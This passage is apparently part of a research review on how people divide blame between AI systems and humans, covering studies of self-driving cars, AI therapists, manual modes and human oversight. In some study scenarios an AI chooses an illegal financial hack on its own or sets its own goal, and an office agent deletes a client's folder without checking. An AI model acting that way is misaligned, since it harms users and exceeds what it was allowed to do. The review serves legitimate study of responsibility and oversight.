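| 5 | Henry, who ordered it | 48 (model), 50 (tool) | 93 | 21 (model), 19 (tool) | 20 |
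| 5 | AI | 70 (model), 79 (tool) | 28 | 24 (model), 21 (tool) | 31 |

When one party chose the hack and the other had not asked for it, the party that people rated as more necessary also received more blame, whether that was Henry or the AI.

The pattern did not hold when one party ordered the hack and the other carried it out. In Study 2, participants thought the losses would have been about equally unlikely without Henry or without the AI, but they gave Henry 87 points of blame and the AI only 47. They also rated Henry as more of a cause (82 versus 62). In Study 3, the AI gave the order and Henry obeyed. Participants again saw both as equally necessary but blamed Henry far more.

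The gap was widest in Study 4. When the story included the developer, participants rated the likelihood that the losses would have happened without Henry at 59, compared with 24 in Study 2. Perhaps they assumed that somebody else would have misused the AI if he hadn't. Yet his blame rating was almost the same, at 88 compared with 87. The comparison is rough because separate groups read slightly different stories, but it is still strong evidence that blame doesn't simply depend on whether the harm would have happened anyway.

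However, whether the harm would have happened anyway is mainly a question about cause. Blame depends more on whether each party should have acted differently. People may easily imagine Henry not giving the order but struggle to imagine the AI refusing it.

The role swap supports this explanation. Participants gave 47 points of blame to an AI that obeyed Henry's order, and 87 to Henry when he obeyed the same order from an AI. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see a human as freer to depart from instructions. If so, participants may have imagined that Henry could refuse but not that the AI could, although developers train many AI systems to refuse such requests. Carro and Lagnado did not ask whether either of them could have refused, so the explanation is untested.

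The reasons people gave in the first study don't settle whether imagined alternatives drive blame. About 26% of the responses mentioned what a party intended or could foresee, 20% mentioned autonomy, and 18% mentioned a broken norm. Someone who mentioned the AI's autonomy could mean that it had other options or that it came up with the hack itself. Carro and Lagnado relate their results to Alicke's culpable control model, which also allows for both.

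More autonomy did not always bring more blame. The AI that set its own goal received about as much blame as the one that chose only the method. Henry still received 49 points of blame for talking about his political plans. Once participants believed the AI had chosen the crime, it made little difference to them where the wish for money had come from.

### Reasons people give for blaming an AI therapist

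Ratings can't show which alternatives people have in mind, but written explanations sometimes can. Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado, in *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, asked 298 people about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after using a mental health service. Some read that she had talked to an AI, and others that it was a person on a helpline. The AI or human therapist was caring, scripted or uncaring, depending on the version.

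Participants blamed the AI and the human therapist about equally for the same behaviour, even though they thought the AI was less able to foresee the harm when it followed a script or was uncaring. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which blame depends mainly on what an agent could have known.

Many participants explained their ratings by describing something that one of the parties should have done. One wrote that the AI should have recognised how serious the crisis was and used more soothing language. Another thought the founder should have trained the software better before releasing it. Such explanations made up 34% of responses when the therapist was uncaring and 31% when it followed a script, but only 13% when it was caring.

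People therefore imagine alternatives for an AI without being prompted. But participants wrote these explanations after rating blame, so they may have been justifying a verdict they had already reached, as Alicke's theory predicts. An uncaring reply also makes a better one easy to think of, so it could increase both blame and counterfactual thinking without either causing the other. Some participants rejected the question, saying that a computer program can't be to blame for anything.

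### Whether the car tried to stop

Researchers have studied blame for self-driving cars more than blame for software agents, partly because a self-driving car and a human driver can have the same accident. In *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024) told 2,647 people about a crash between another car and either a taxi driver or a self-driving car at a busy junction. At first the story didn't make clear what had gone wrong, and participants blamed the self-driving car slightly more than the taxi driver (64 out of 100, against 60).

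They then read five more facts, each in one of two versions. These covered whether the driver or car had wanted the crash, had caused it on purpose, could have foreseen it, was good at driving, and had tried to prevent it. After that, the difference between car and driver disappeared. People may have made assumptions about machines where the first story lacked detail, then dropped those assumptions once they had better information.

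Stojilović and colleagues called the last fact "prevention effort", and it had one of the largest effects on blame. In the 14 versions of the story that attracted the most blame, the car or driver had not tried to prevent the crash. Effort reduced blame in much the same way for cars and drivers.

Imagined alternatives could explain this. Someone who reads that the car braked hard can no longer complain that it should have braked, so there are fewer alternatives to imagine. But trying to stop also suggests that the driver cared about the other person, which might reduce blame whatever people imagine. Stojilović and colleagues changed what the car did but didn't ask participants what else they thought it could have done.

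The result for ability seems to contradict the counterfactual explanation. Agents described as less capable received 4.6 points more blame, although a less capable driver should have fewer ways to avoid a crash. Stojilović and colleagues point out that they had described general driving skill, not the ability to prevent this particular crash. A bad driver may seem more likely to have caused the trouble. The researchers also combined the facts in every possible way, so some of the 64 versions were hard to believe, such as one in which the driver crashed on purpose but also tried to prevent the crash.

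### What people expect a machine to manage

Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) at Cardiff University tested ability more directly in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* by varying the kind of skill that would have prevented an accident. They first showed 206 people six traffic scenarios with different outcomes. Half read that an advanced autonomous system was in control, and half that an experienced human was driving. Both had an excellent safety record. In five of the scenarios, participants blamed the autonomous system more than the human driver. The difference appeared after accidents but not after near misses.

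The sixth scenario had the opposite result. In it, a car drives round a stopped bus, and pedestrians step out from in front of the bus. Experienced drivers know that people who get off a bus often cross the road, so participants may have thought that a human should have anticipated the danger.

Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation in a second experiment with 200 people, in which each scenario had an obvious warning or a weak one. For example, a pedestrian looked both ways while facing the road in one version and facing away from it in the other. In another scenario, two people at the kerb were either quarrelling or chatting before one of them stepped out. Participants blamed the machine more when the warning was weak and the human more when it was obvious. The effect was small (p = 0.032).

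Zhang and colleagues conclude that people expect machines to react faster and humans to be better at predicting what will happen next, so the alternatives people imagine depend on who is driving. A person who reads about a sudden danger pictures the machine braking instantly, but doesn't expect the same of a human. The results fit this explanation better than a general dislike of machines, because dislike wouldn't make people blame the human more when the warning was clear. The experiments measured only blame and trust, so it is an inference that people imagined these alternatives.

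People's expectations of AI agents may also be out of date. Software that predicts what pedestrians will do might spot the danger near the bus better than a human could, and people who didn't know this would be too lenient if it failed to. People would similarly misjudge an agent that deleted a folder if they assumed that every office agent can read a thousand files in a second but never considered that it could ask a colleague.

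In *Should AI be allowed to break the law?*, Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues in the Cardiff group later used norm theory to predict how people would blame machines for what they call discretionary actions, such as crossing the line in the middle of the road to avoid a pedestrian or let an ambulance through. These actions are unusual for any driver, but they should seem even more unusual for a machine because people expect machines to follow rules. If the action ends in a collision, people should therefore find it easier to imagine the machine staying in its lane, and blame it more than a human who did the same.

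The prediction was only partly right. Participants blamed self-driving cars more than human drivers for crossing solid white lines, which is illegal in Britain. When the cars crossed broken lines, which is legal when safe, the difference in blame depended on how urgent the situation was. Norm theory can explain the result for illegal actions, but a simpler explanation is that people believe machines should never break the law. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to measure how easily people imagined the car staying in its lane.

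A machine can also cause trouble by keeping to its usual course. In 2023, a Waymo self-driving car in Phoenix brought traffic to a halt when it did not follow a police officer's direction to take another route because of a parade. A frustrated passenger would probably have imagined the car doing something more unusual than what it did. Zhang, Marcinkiewicz and colleagues expected people to be more forgiving when a machine fails to take such an action, because people don't think machines can depart from the rules.

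### Judges and self-driving taxis

Legal training doesn't seem to remove these differences. In *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022) gave 967 judges from the United States and Canada short cases in which a taxi hits a pedestrian after sunlight reflected from a mirrored building fools either a human driver's eyes or a self-driving taxi's sensors. The judges read that both kinds of taxi had similar accident rates.

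In the first study, 531 judges divided the fault for a crash between a taxi and a pedestrian who was crossing illegally and had glanced at her phone. They assigned more fault to the taxi when it was self-driving than when a human drove it. This difference could affect the pedestrian's compensation, because she would recover nothing if a judge found her more than 50% at fault, and would otherwise receive more if her share of the fault were smaller.

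Imagined alternatives could explain that result. The judges may have thought that a machine should have other sensors that glare doesn't affect, while a dazzled human has only their eyes. But Rachlinski and Wistrich didn't ask the judges what they had imagined.

The second study is harder to explain this way. The taxi company had already accepted full liability, so the judges only had to set compensation for pain and suffering. They awarded more when the taxi was self-driving, even though the injuries were the same. What the taxi could have done no longer mattered to the decision, so the higher awards suggest a more general negative reaction to the machine.

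The evidence that people award more compensation for unusual harm is weak, since Kutscher and Feldman twice failed to replicate the robbery experiment behind that claim. It therefore gives little support to a supporter of norm theory who answers that being hit by a driverless taxi is an unusual way to be hurt.

Rachlinski and Wistrich also review studies in which the self-driving car wasn't at fault. Adam Waytz and colleagues put people in a driving simulator and had another car cause an accident. People who were driving blamed the other car, but those whose car drove itself blamed their own car's system. In a study by Peng Liu and colleagues, participants reacted more negatively to crashes involving self-driving cars and held the cars more responsible, even when somebody else had caused the crash.

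One possible reason is that a novel machine draws attention, so people think about what it might have done to avoid the other car's mistake. Kahneman and Tversky found something similar when they drew attention to the teenage driver in their story about Mr Jones. Liu and colleagues proposed instead that the crashes provoked stronger negative feelings, which made them seem more serious. To choose between the two explanations, researchers could ask people which vehicle they imagine acting differently, then draw attention to the other one and see whether people blame it more.

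### Compared with what?

People who agree on the facts of an accident can still disagree about blame if they compare the machine with different alternatives. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 30 miles an hour when a pedestrian steps into the road 20 metres ahead. The car takes 0.7 seconds to react, then brakes, slowing by 7 metres per second every second. It hits the pedestrian at about 12.5 miles an hour.

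An attentive human who took 1.5 seconds to react would have travelled just over 20 metres before braking and hit the pedestrian at the full 30 miles an hour. A near-perfect machine that reacted in 0.2 seconds would have stopped after about 15.5 metres. A more cautious design might have slowed to 20 miles an hour on seeing someone at the kerb, then stopped within 12 metres even with the slower reaction. These figures are invented, but they show how much the imagined outcome depends on which alternative people use for comparison.

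| Compared with | What would have happened | Judgement of the car |
|---|---|---|
| An attentive human | A collision at 30 miles an hour | It reduced the harm |
| A near-perfect machine | No collision | It reacted too slowly |
| A more cautious design | No collision | Its developer should have made it slow down |

All three counterfactuals are true, but they differ in whether the car could have taken the alternative. If its hardware took 0.7 seconds to react, it could not have reacted in 0.2, so the second comparison is a complaint about the limits of the technology or the choice of parts. The third is a complaint about the designers' choices, since the car couldn't follow a policy it didn't have.

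Participants in Stojilović and colleagues' study do seem to have looked beyond the car when assigning blame. They gave the taxi company 68 points of blame when the car drove itself and 35 when a human drove. The self-driving car's programmer received 71 points, compared with 21 for the human driver's instructor. One possible explanation, which the study didn't test, is that people find it easy to imagine a programmer writing better code but don't think an instructor could have prevented one driver's mistake years later.

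When the AI chose the hack in Carro and Lagnado's fourth study, the story itself included the alternative of a better development process, in which proper safety tests could have revealed the problem in advance. Participants gave the developer 82 points of blame and the AI 68. They also read that Henry had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although he might have stopped the hack in time by watching it. Despite this obvious alternative, he received only 36 points, down from 50 in the second study, where the story mentioned neither the developer nor supervision. An available alternative may therefore add little blame when somebody else seems to have had a stronger duty to act.

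Lawyers have worried for years about which comparison juries will choose. Rachlinski and Wistrich cite the legal scholars Marchant and Bazzi, who argued that several factors would encourage lawyers to sue the makers of self-driving cars over accidents for which they wouldn't sue a human driver. They also quote a 2018 RAND report on insurance, which said that juries tend to understand mistakes by people but not by machines. A juror who has driven for years can easily picture being dazzled by the sun, but may have no idea what to expect of a sensor and so compare it with one that never fails.

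Courts could make the comparison less important by adopting strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm its product causes whether or not anyone was careless. A judge would then not have to decide whether an attentive human would have stopped in time. Rachlinski and Wistrich ask whether this rule would suit self-driving cars. Their second study suggests that judges might still award too much, because people's reactions to machines can affect the size of a payment as well as the finding of fault.

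People judging software agents face the same choice of comparison. Suppose the agent on the office server deleted the client's folder because it relied on a note that wrongly listed a second copy in the archive. If a careful human administrator would also have trusted the note, the agent did nothing wrong by that standard. A manager who compares it with an agent that opens the archive and checks every file will still find fault with it. Someone else might say that the firm should have used software that keeps deleted files for thirty days, so that neither the agent nor the administrator could have done much damage.

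## How blame is divided between an AI and the people who could have stepped in

An AI system that does serious work usually has a person nearby who is supposed to step in when it goes wrong, such as a driver or an employee with a stop button. After an accident, people can imagine either the machine or the person acting differently. Like the machine, the person has a limited set of options, which may be smaller than it looks, since a driver with half a second to react can do little with a steering wheel.

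### A manual mode that couldn't help

Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more for an AI's mistake if the AI had a manual mode, a setting that lets the human take over. This was true even when the human lacked the time or ability to do so. The physician Dinerstein (2024) describes the experiments in *The Illusion of Control*.

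In one study, 97 Americans chose between two self-driving cars that were identical except that one had a manual mode and cost 10% more. Most chose the one with the manual mode, although they knew that the cars drove themselves more safely than people do and arrived sooner.

Next, 136 Norwegians read about a crash set in 2035. A self-driving car that is safer than a human driver swerves into traffic and hits another car, severely injuring both drivers. Half the participants read that the car could only drive itself, and the rest read that it had a manual mode but the owner had chosen the autonomous one. On seven-point scales, participants rated the owner's moral responsibility, how much criticism and punishment the owner deserved, and how angry they felt. They also rated how liable the owner and the manufacturer were for the damage.

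When the car had a manual mode, participants condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable, though still more liable than the owner. People who owned cars with some self-driving ability gave similar answers.

The pattern also held outside driving. Arnestad and colleagues wrote stories about a robot surgeon that mistook a healthy artery for a tumour, an AI radiologist that missed an early cancer, and a stock-picking program that put a widow's money into a company hours before it went bankrupt. In each case, giving the system a manual mode led participants to blame the human more and the manufacturer or hospital less.

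The story about the crash allows two upward counterfactuals. In one, the owner grabs the wheel as the car swerves, which may have been impossible. In the other, the owner drives the whole way by hand, which the manual mode allowed. But driving by hand would have been riskier, since the car was the safer driver. Someone who faults the owner for letting the car drive is judging the decision by its result, much as Baron and Hershey's participants judged the doctor.

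In the last experiment, 454 Americans read that a self-driving car had injured a child. Some read that the AI was less likely than a human to make mistakes, and others that it was equally likely. Participants blamed the human even when the AI was safer. Arnestad and colleagues suggest that people accept that the AI is safer in general but think a human could have done better at that moment.

### What the mediation analysis shows

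The last experiment also measured two possible reasons for the extra blame. One was how much participants thought the human had caused the accident. The other was counterfactual thinking, or how much they thought the human could have changed the outcome by acting differently. A manual mode increased both, and both were associated with more blame.

Arnestad and colleagues tested these explanations with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They checked whether a manual mode makes people think more about what the human could have done, and whether people who think more about this also assign more blame. If the manual mode had increased blame without affecting this counterfactual thinking, imagined alternatives would have been an unlikely cause.

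But the researchers randomly assigned only the manual mode, and merely measured what participants thought. A participant who already blamed the owner might have justified it by saying that the owner should have taken over, as Alicke's theory predicts, and the analysis would give the same result. The two reasons also overlap, because people use counterfactuals to judge causes. A stronger experiment would tell some participants that taking over would have led to the same crash. If the manual mode still made them blame the owner just as much more, the imagined rescue could not be the reason.

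### Blaming drivers who couldn't react in time

In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) asked 250 people directly how able a driver was to step in. The participants read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then met an unfamiliar situation and signalled the driver to take over immediately. The driver failed to do so and the car crashed.

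The driver had been paying full attention in one version and was distracted in four others, either deliberately, such as by looking for a podcast, or accidentally, such as by daydreaming about a holiday. Participants rated distracted drivers' awareness of the road about 31 points lower on a 100-point scale, and thought that less aware drivers were less able to take over.

Participants held the driver far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer, and their ratings of the driver's ability did not predict how much responsibility they assigned to the driver. They rated distracted drivers about 10 points more responsible than attentive ones, whether the drivers had chosen the distraction or their minds had wandered.

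Participants may have been imagining that the driver had stayed alert earlier on. It is fair to blame a driver for reading the news at the wheel, but harder to justify blaming one for daydreaming, since people are bad at supervising a machine that rarely requires intervention. Participants also assigned most of the responsibility to the attentive driver, who had no distraction to be blamed for.

These results cast doubt on whether giving people accurate information about what a person could have done would correct blame. Participants already recognised that the driver was less able to act, and this made no clear difference to the blame they assigned. However, the stories never said that taking over was impossible, so participants may have thought that even a poor chance of avoiding the crash was enough to justify blame.

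### When both drivers make a mistake

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues studied cars with a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's errors. Either driver could be a human or a machine. In the first study, 786 people read two stories in which a pedestrian died. In one, the main driver was steering safely and the backup steered into the pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian, and the backup could have swerved safely into the next lane but did nothing.

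When only the backup made a mistake, participants rated it about 64 points higher than the main driver for blame and cause on a 100-point scale, and it hardly mattered which of them was human. When both made a mistake, participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine.

The difference arose because participants were more lenient towards machines that had a human partner. The table shows the average rating of the machine (or the company that made it) when nobody prevented the death.

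| Study | Machine's role | Human's role | Rating of the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Main driver | Backup | 57 |
| 1 | Backup | Main driver | 53 |
| 1 | Both | None | 68 |
| 2 | Main driver | Backup | 60 |
| 2 | Backup | Main driver | 49 |
| 2 | Only driver | None | 76 |

Either driver could have saved the pedestrian, so the facts of the story can't explain why the human received more blame. The story also described the safe alternative, so participants did not have to think of it themselves. They may have found it easier to imagine the human taking it, but Awad and Levine did not measure this. They leave the reason open, and mention research showing that people prefer to explain events by someone's voluntary action rather than by a physical cause.

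Having the last chance to act made little difference either. In one study the backup driver received about 7 points less blame than the main driver, and in the others the gap was under 2 points. Miller and Gunasegaram's coin game had a different result, but its two tosses were independent, whereas a backup driver responds to what the main driver does.

The gap between human and machine was smaller in later studies, at about 11 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles and less than 3 in a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and Levine worry that juries will be too lenient with carmakers when a driver was also at fault, and point out that regulators had to step in before manufacturers made cars that protected people in a crash. A gap that small only weakly supports their worry about juries. The judges in Rachlinski and Wistrich's study were harsher on a self-driving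 taxi than on a human driver, but nobody in that taxi was supposed to supervise it.

### Working side by side

People don't always favour the machine when dividing blame between it and a human. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which 628 people read about humans and machines acting independently in driving, medicine and war. Participants blamed an agent more if it had broken a norm, and the increase was about the same for humans and machines. In the third study, more blame for one agent meant less for the other, whichever was human.

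In Awad and Levine's study, one driver drove and the other supervised, while in Meier and colleagues' study, humans and machines acted on their own. People may assume that a human who shares control of a car with a machine is ultimately in charge, but not assume this when the two work separately. Neither study tested this explanation. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick report in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm* that blame also shifts to other parties when human drivers or soldiers are less involved in the harm.

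Meier and colleagues' third study suggests that a manual mode could also protect a manufacturer by giving people someone else to blame, because the more they blame that person, the less they blame the company.

### More credit than blame

*Intelligence brings responsibility*, by Louis Longin and colleagues (2023), looked at an AI that only gives advice. In its scenarios, a driver reaches a junction in poor visibility while another car approaches with right of way. An AI assistant warns the driver by voice, warns them by vibrating the steering wheel, or is switched off. The driver then either crashes or avoids a crash. The main study had 746 participants and a follow-up had 194.

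Participants held the AI assistant partly responsible even though they described it as a tool, but they did not hold a purely mechanical warning system responsible. They also gave the AI more credit when the driver avoided a crash than blame when the driver crashed, but showed no such difference in how they judged the human. Longin told PsyPost (2023) that people may relax their standards when nobody is hurt, which makes it easier to credit a machine than to blame it.

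Stuart and Kneer's result for robots was weaker but in the same direction. Their worry about risk-taking would also apply to an assistant trained on users' ratings, though this is a guess, because Longin and colleagues' participants were judging responsibility in a story rather than rating an assistant.

### Taking responsibility for an AI colleague

Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, found that people are less inclined to protect themselves by blaming a colleague when that colleague is an AI rather than a human. In four experiments, 1,801 participants read about a team that processed bank loans, made up of either two people or one person and an AI. In the scenario, an investigation found that the team had made a mistake but did not identify which member was at fault.

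Participants divided responsibility on a slider from 0 (the employee had none) to 100 (the employee had all of it). In some versions they imagined being the employee, and in others they judged someone else.

| The team's mistake | Employee | Employee's share with an AI | Employee's share with a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminatory lending | Participant | 48 | 41 |
| Falsified financial records | Someone else | 65 | 51 |
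| Wrong file numbers | Someone else | 65 | 54 |
| Loans that clients couldn't repay | Participant | 59 | 48 |
| Discriminatory lending (repeated) | Someone else | 64 | 55 |
| Discriminatory lending (repeated) | Participant | 56 | 45 |

The employee's share was always higher with an AI, by about 7 to 13 points. Participants still wanted to protect themselves, though, and in the last experiment they took about 9 points less responsibility when they were the employee than they gave to someone else in the same position.

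Nyilasy and colleagues think the reason is perceived autonomy. People see an AI as bound by its instructions and a human as free to question or override it. In the second experiment, where participants also compared how autonomous the two team members were, working with an AI added 12.2 points to the employee's share. The mediation analysis divides this as follows:

total effect (12.2) = effect through perceived autonomy (5.3) + remaining effect (6.8)

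Perceived autonomy therefore accounts for a little under half of the effect (the parts don't quite add up because of rounding). The analysis has the same weakness as Arnestad and colleagues', and participants rated autonomy after they had divided the responsibility. Someone who had just assigned most of it to the employee might have rated the employee as more autonomous to be consistent.

The researchers tested two other explanations. Working with an AI did not make participants feel their own worth was under threat. They thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this did not predict how they divided responsibility. That seems to conflict with Dawtry and Callan's finding that people blame a device more when they see more agency in it. However, the loan study's questions about mind covered abilities such as remembering and understanding feelings, while Dawtry and Callan's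 idea of agency includes the freedom to choose.

As with Carro and Lagnado's stories, people may find it easier to imagine the human acting differently than to imagine the AI doing so, but the researchers did not ask participants what they imagined. The experiments also covered only one kind of work, and the researchers did not preregister them.

### Passengers with no controls

A fully driverless car has no steering wheel or pedals, so the person inside cannot take over. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2024), in *Not in Control, but Liable?*, compared the owner of such a car, a passenger in a driverless taxi and a passenger in an ordinary taxi. They ran seven experiments, six in China and one in South Korea, with 2,668 people in total. In the usual story, the vehicle hits a pedestrian who suddenly steps into the road while the person inside is looking at a phone.

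Most participants divided 10 points of responsibility between the person inside the vehicle and someone else, who was the driver for ordinary taxis and the manufacturer or operator for driverless vehicles. Across five of the experiments, compared with passengers in ordinary taxis, owners of driverless cars received about 1.07 standard deviations more responsibility and passengers in driverless taxis received about 0.67 more.

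An ordinary taxi has a human driver to blame, which might leave less blame for the passenger. In one experiment, Zhai and colleagues avoided forcing this trade-off by having participants rate the passenger on a separate scale, and the result was the same. It also held when participants imagined being the passenger. When the person was waiting for the vehicle, participants still held owners more responsible, but their ratings of passengers of driverless and ordinary taxis no longer differed.

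Participants in both countries judged that all three people had about the same control over the driving, so perceived control couldn't explain the difference in responsibility. Zhai and colleagues had expected people to wrongly think that passengers in driverless cars had more control.

Foreseeability explained part of the difference. Participants agreed more strongly that users of driverless vehicles should have expected such an accident. On the 10-point scale, this accounted for 0.81 of the roughly 2 extra points that owners received, and 0.48 of the roughly 1 extra point for passengers in driverless taxis. But participants answered these questions after dividing the responsibility, and saying that someone should have expected an accident is already close to accusing them.

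Even though the passenger had no control over the driving, people may still blame them because they can imagine the passenger taking an ordinary taxi instead. Zhai and colleagues mention counterfactual thinking and a general bias against people who use driverless cars as possible explanations. If norm theory is right, blame for these passengers should fall as driverless taxis become an ordinary way to travel, but Zhai and colleagues did not test this.

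### Following or overriding advice

If the exceptionality effect also holds for doctors who receive advice from an AI, then while few doctors use AI, those who follow its advice and are wrong should feel more regret than those who rely on ordinary judgement and are wrong. Once nearly all doctors follow AI advice, those who override it and are wrong should feel more regret.

Routine use could also change which option feels like doing nothing. If the software has already entered its advice on a form, a doctor who accepts it leaves things as they are, while one who rejects it has to act. The action effect would then add to the regret of overriding. The rejected advice also stays in the patient's record, which makes "if only she had listened" very easy to imagine, whereas a doctor who follows bad advice may never have written down a different opinion.

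The person expected to feel the most regret may not be the one who gets the most blame. In the hitchhiker question, people expected one driver to feel more regret but the other to be criticized more. Patients and juries may judge a doctor by what they think a good doctor does, regardless of how common it is to rely on AI. According to Dinerstein, courts have held people liable both for using an aircraft's autopilot and for failing to use it.

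*Moral reasoning in a digital age* (Leichtmann, Hinterreiter and colleagues, 2024) studied blame after an AI gave wrong advice about whether mushrooms were safe to eat. People blamed the AI less when it explained how it had classified the mushroom. In a follow-up, how much people blamed each party depended on whether they thought it had a duty to prevent the mistake and was able to. People also tended to blame themselves according to how able they were to recognise the wrong classification.

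This fits Malle's path model, in which duty and ability both affect blame for unintended harm. It also suggests that explanations could shift blame to the user, because someone who can see why an AI reached its answer is more likely to spot the error. It doesn't test whether doctors draw more blame for overriding AI advice as that advice becomes routine. Testing that would require an experiment that holds the advice and the harm constant and changes only how many other doctors follow the AI.

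### Oversight in name only

Laws such as the European Union's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk AI systems. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) reports mixed evidence that this oversight works. It also notes the irony that developers often build these systems to outperform human experts, then ask the same experts to supervise them.

An overseer who can't change the outcome may not feel responsible for it. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a delivery drone and chose how to respond to ten emergencies, with seven seconds for each decision. The screen always showed six actions, but an AI disabled the ones it judged unsafe, leaving six, four, two or one to choose from. Participants could also reject every action, though they rarely did. In the last emergency, the drone crashed whatever they chose.

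People who had only one action available felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six, who all felt about equally responsible. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without weakening an overseer's sense of responsibility, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against "pseudo-choices", such as offering one sensible action and one useless one.

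Outsiders may judge overseers more harshly than overseers judge themselves. In Arnestad and colleagues' experiments, the mere presence of a manual mode increased blame, and Beckers and colleagues' participants blamed drivers they knew were less able to react. An overseer with no useful option could therefore feel little responsibility and still receive much of the blame. To confirm this, researchers would need to ask overseers and observers about the same accident.

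Suppose the design firm gives its employee a stop button after the agent deletes the client's folder. The agent now announces each deletion two seconds before it happens, but the employee needs at least twenty seconds to open the folder and check its contents. The employee can't prevent a mistaken deletion without stopping the agent every time. After the next mistaken deletion, "you could have pressed stop" will still be true in the loose sense, and a manager who has never timed the check may find it convincing.

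Companies can benefit from this confusion. *Litigating Partial Autonomy* (Robertson, 2024) describes carmakers' argument that drivers are fully responsible when driver-assistance systems fail, because the systems require constant supervision. Robertson thinks this argument is probably both legally wrong and unfair, since carmakers have worked hard to make drivers trust the systems. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, prosecutors charged the backup driver but not the company, although the car had also failed to brake in time.

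People who could have supervised an AI don't always get much blame. In one of Carro and Lagnado's stories, a user left an AI unattended and still received far less blame than its developer. But when an overseer does take the blame, the developer may lose useful feedback. If the firm records the second loss as the employee's failure to press stop, nobody marks the agent's decision to delete the folder as a mistake, and the agent gets no feedback that would teach it to check first.
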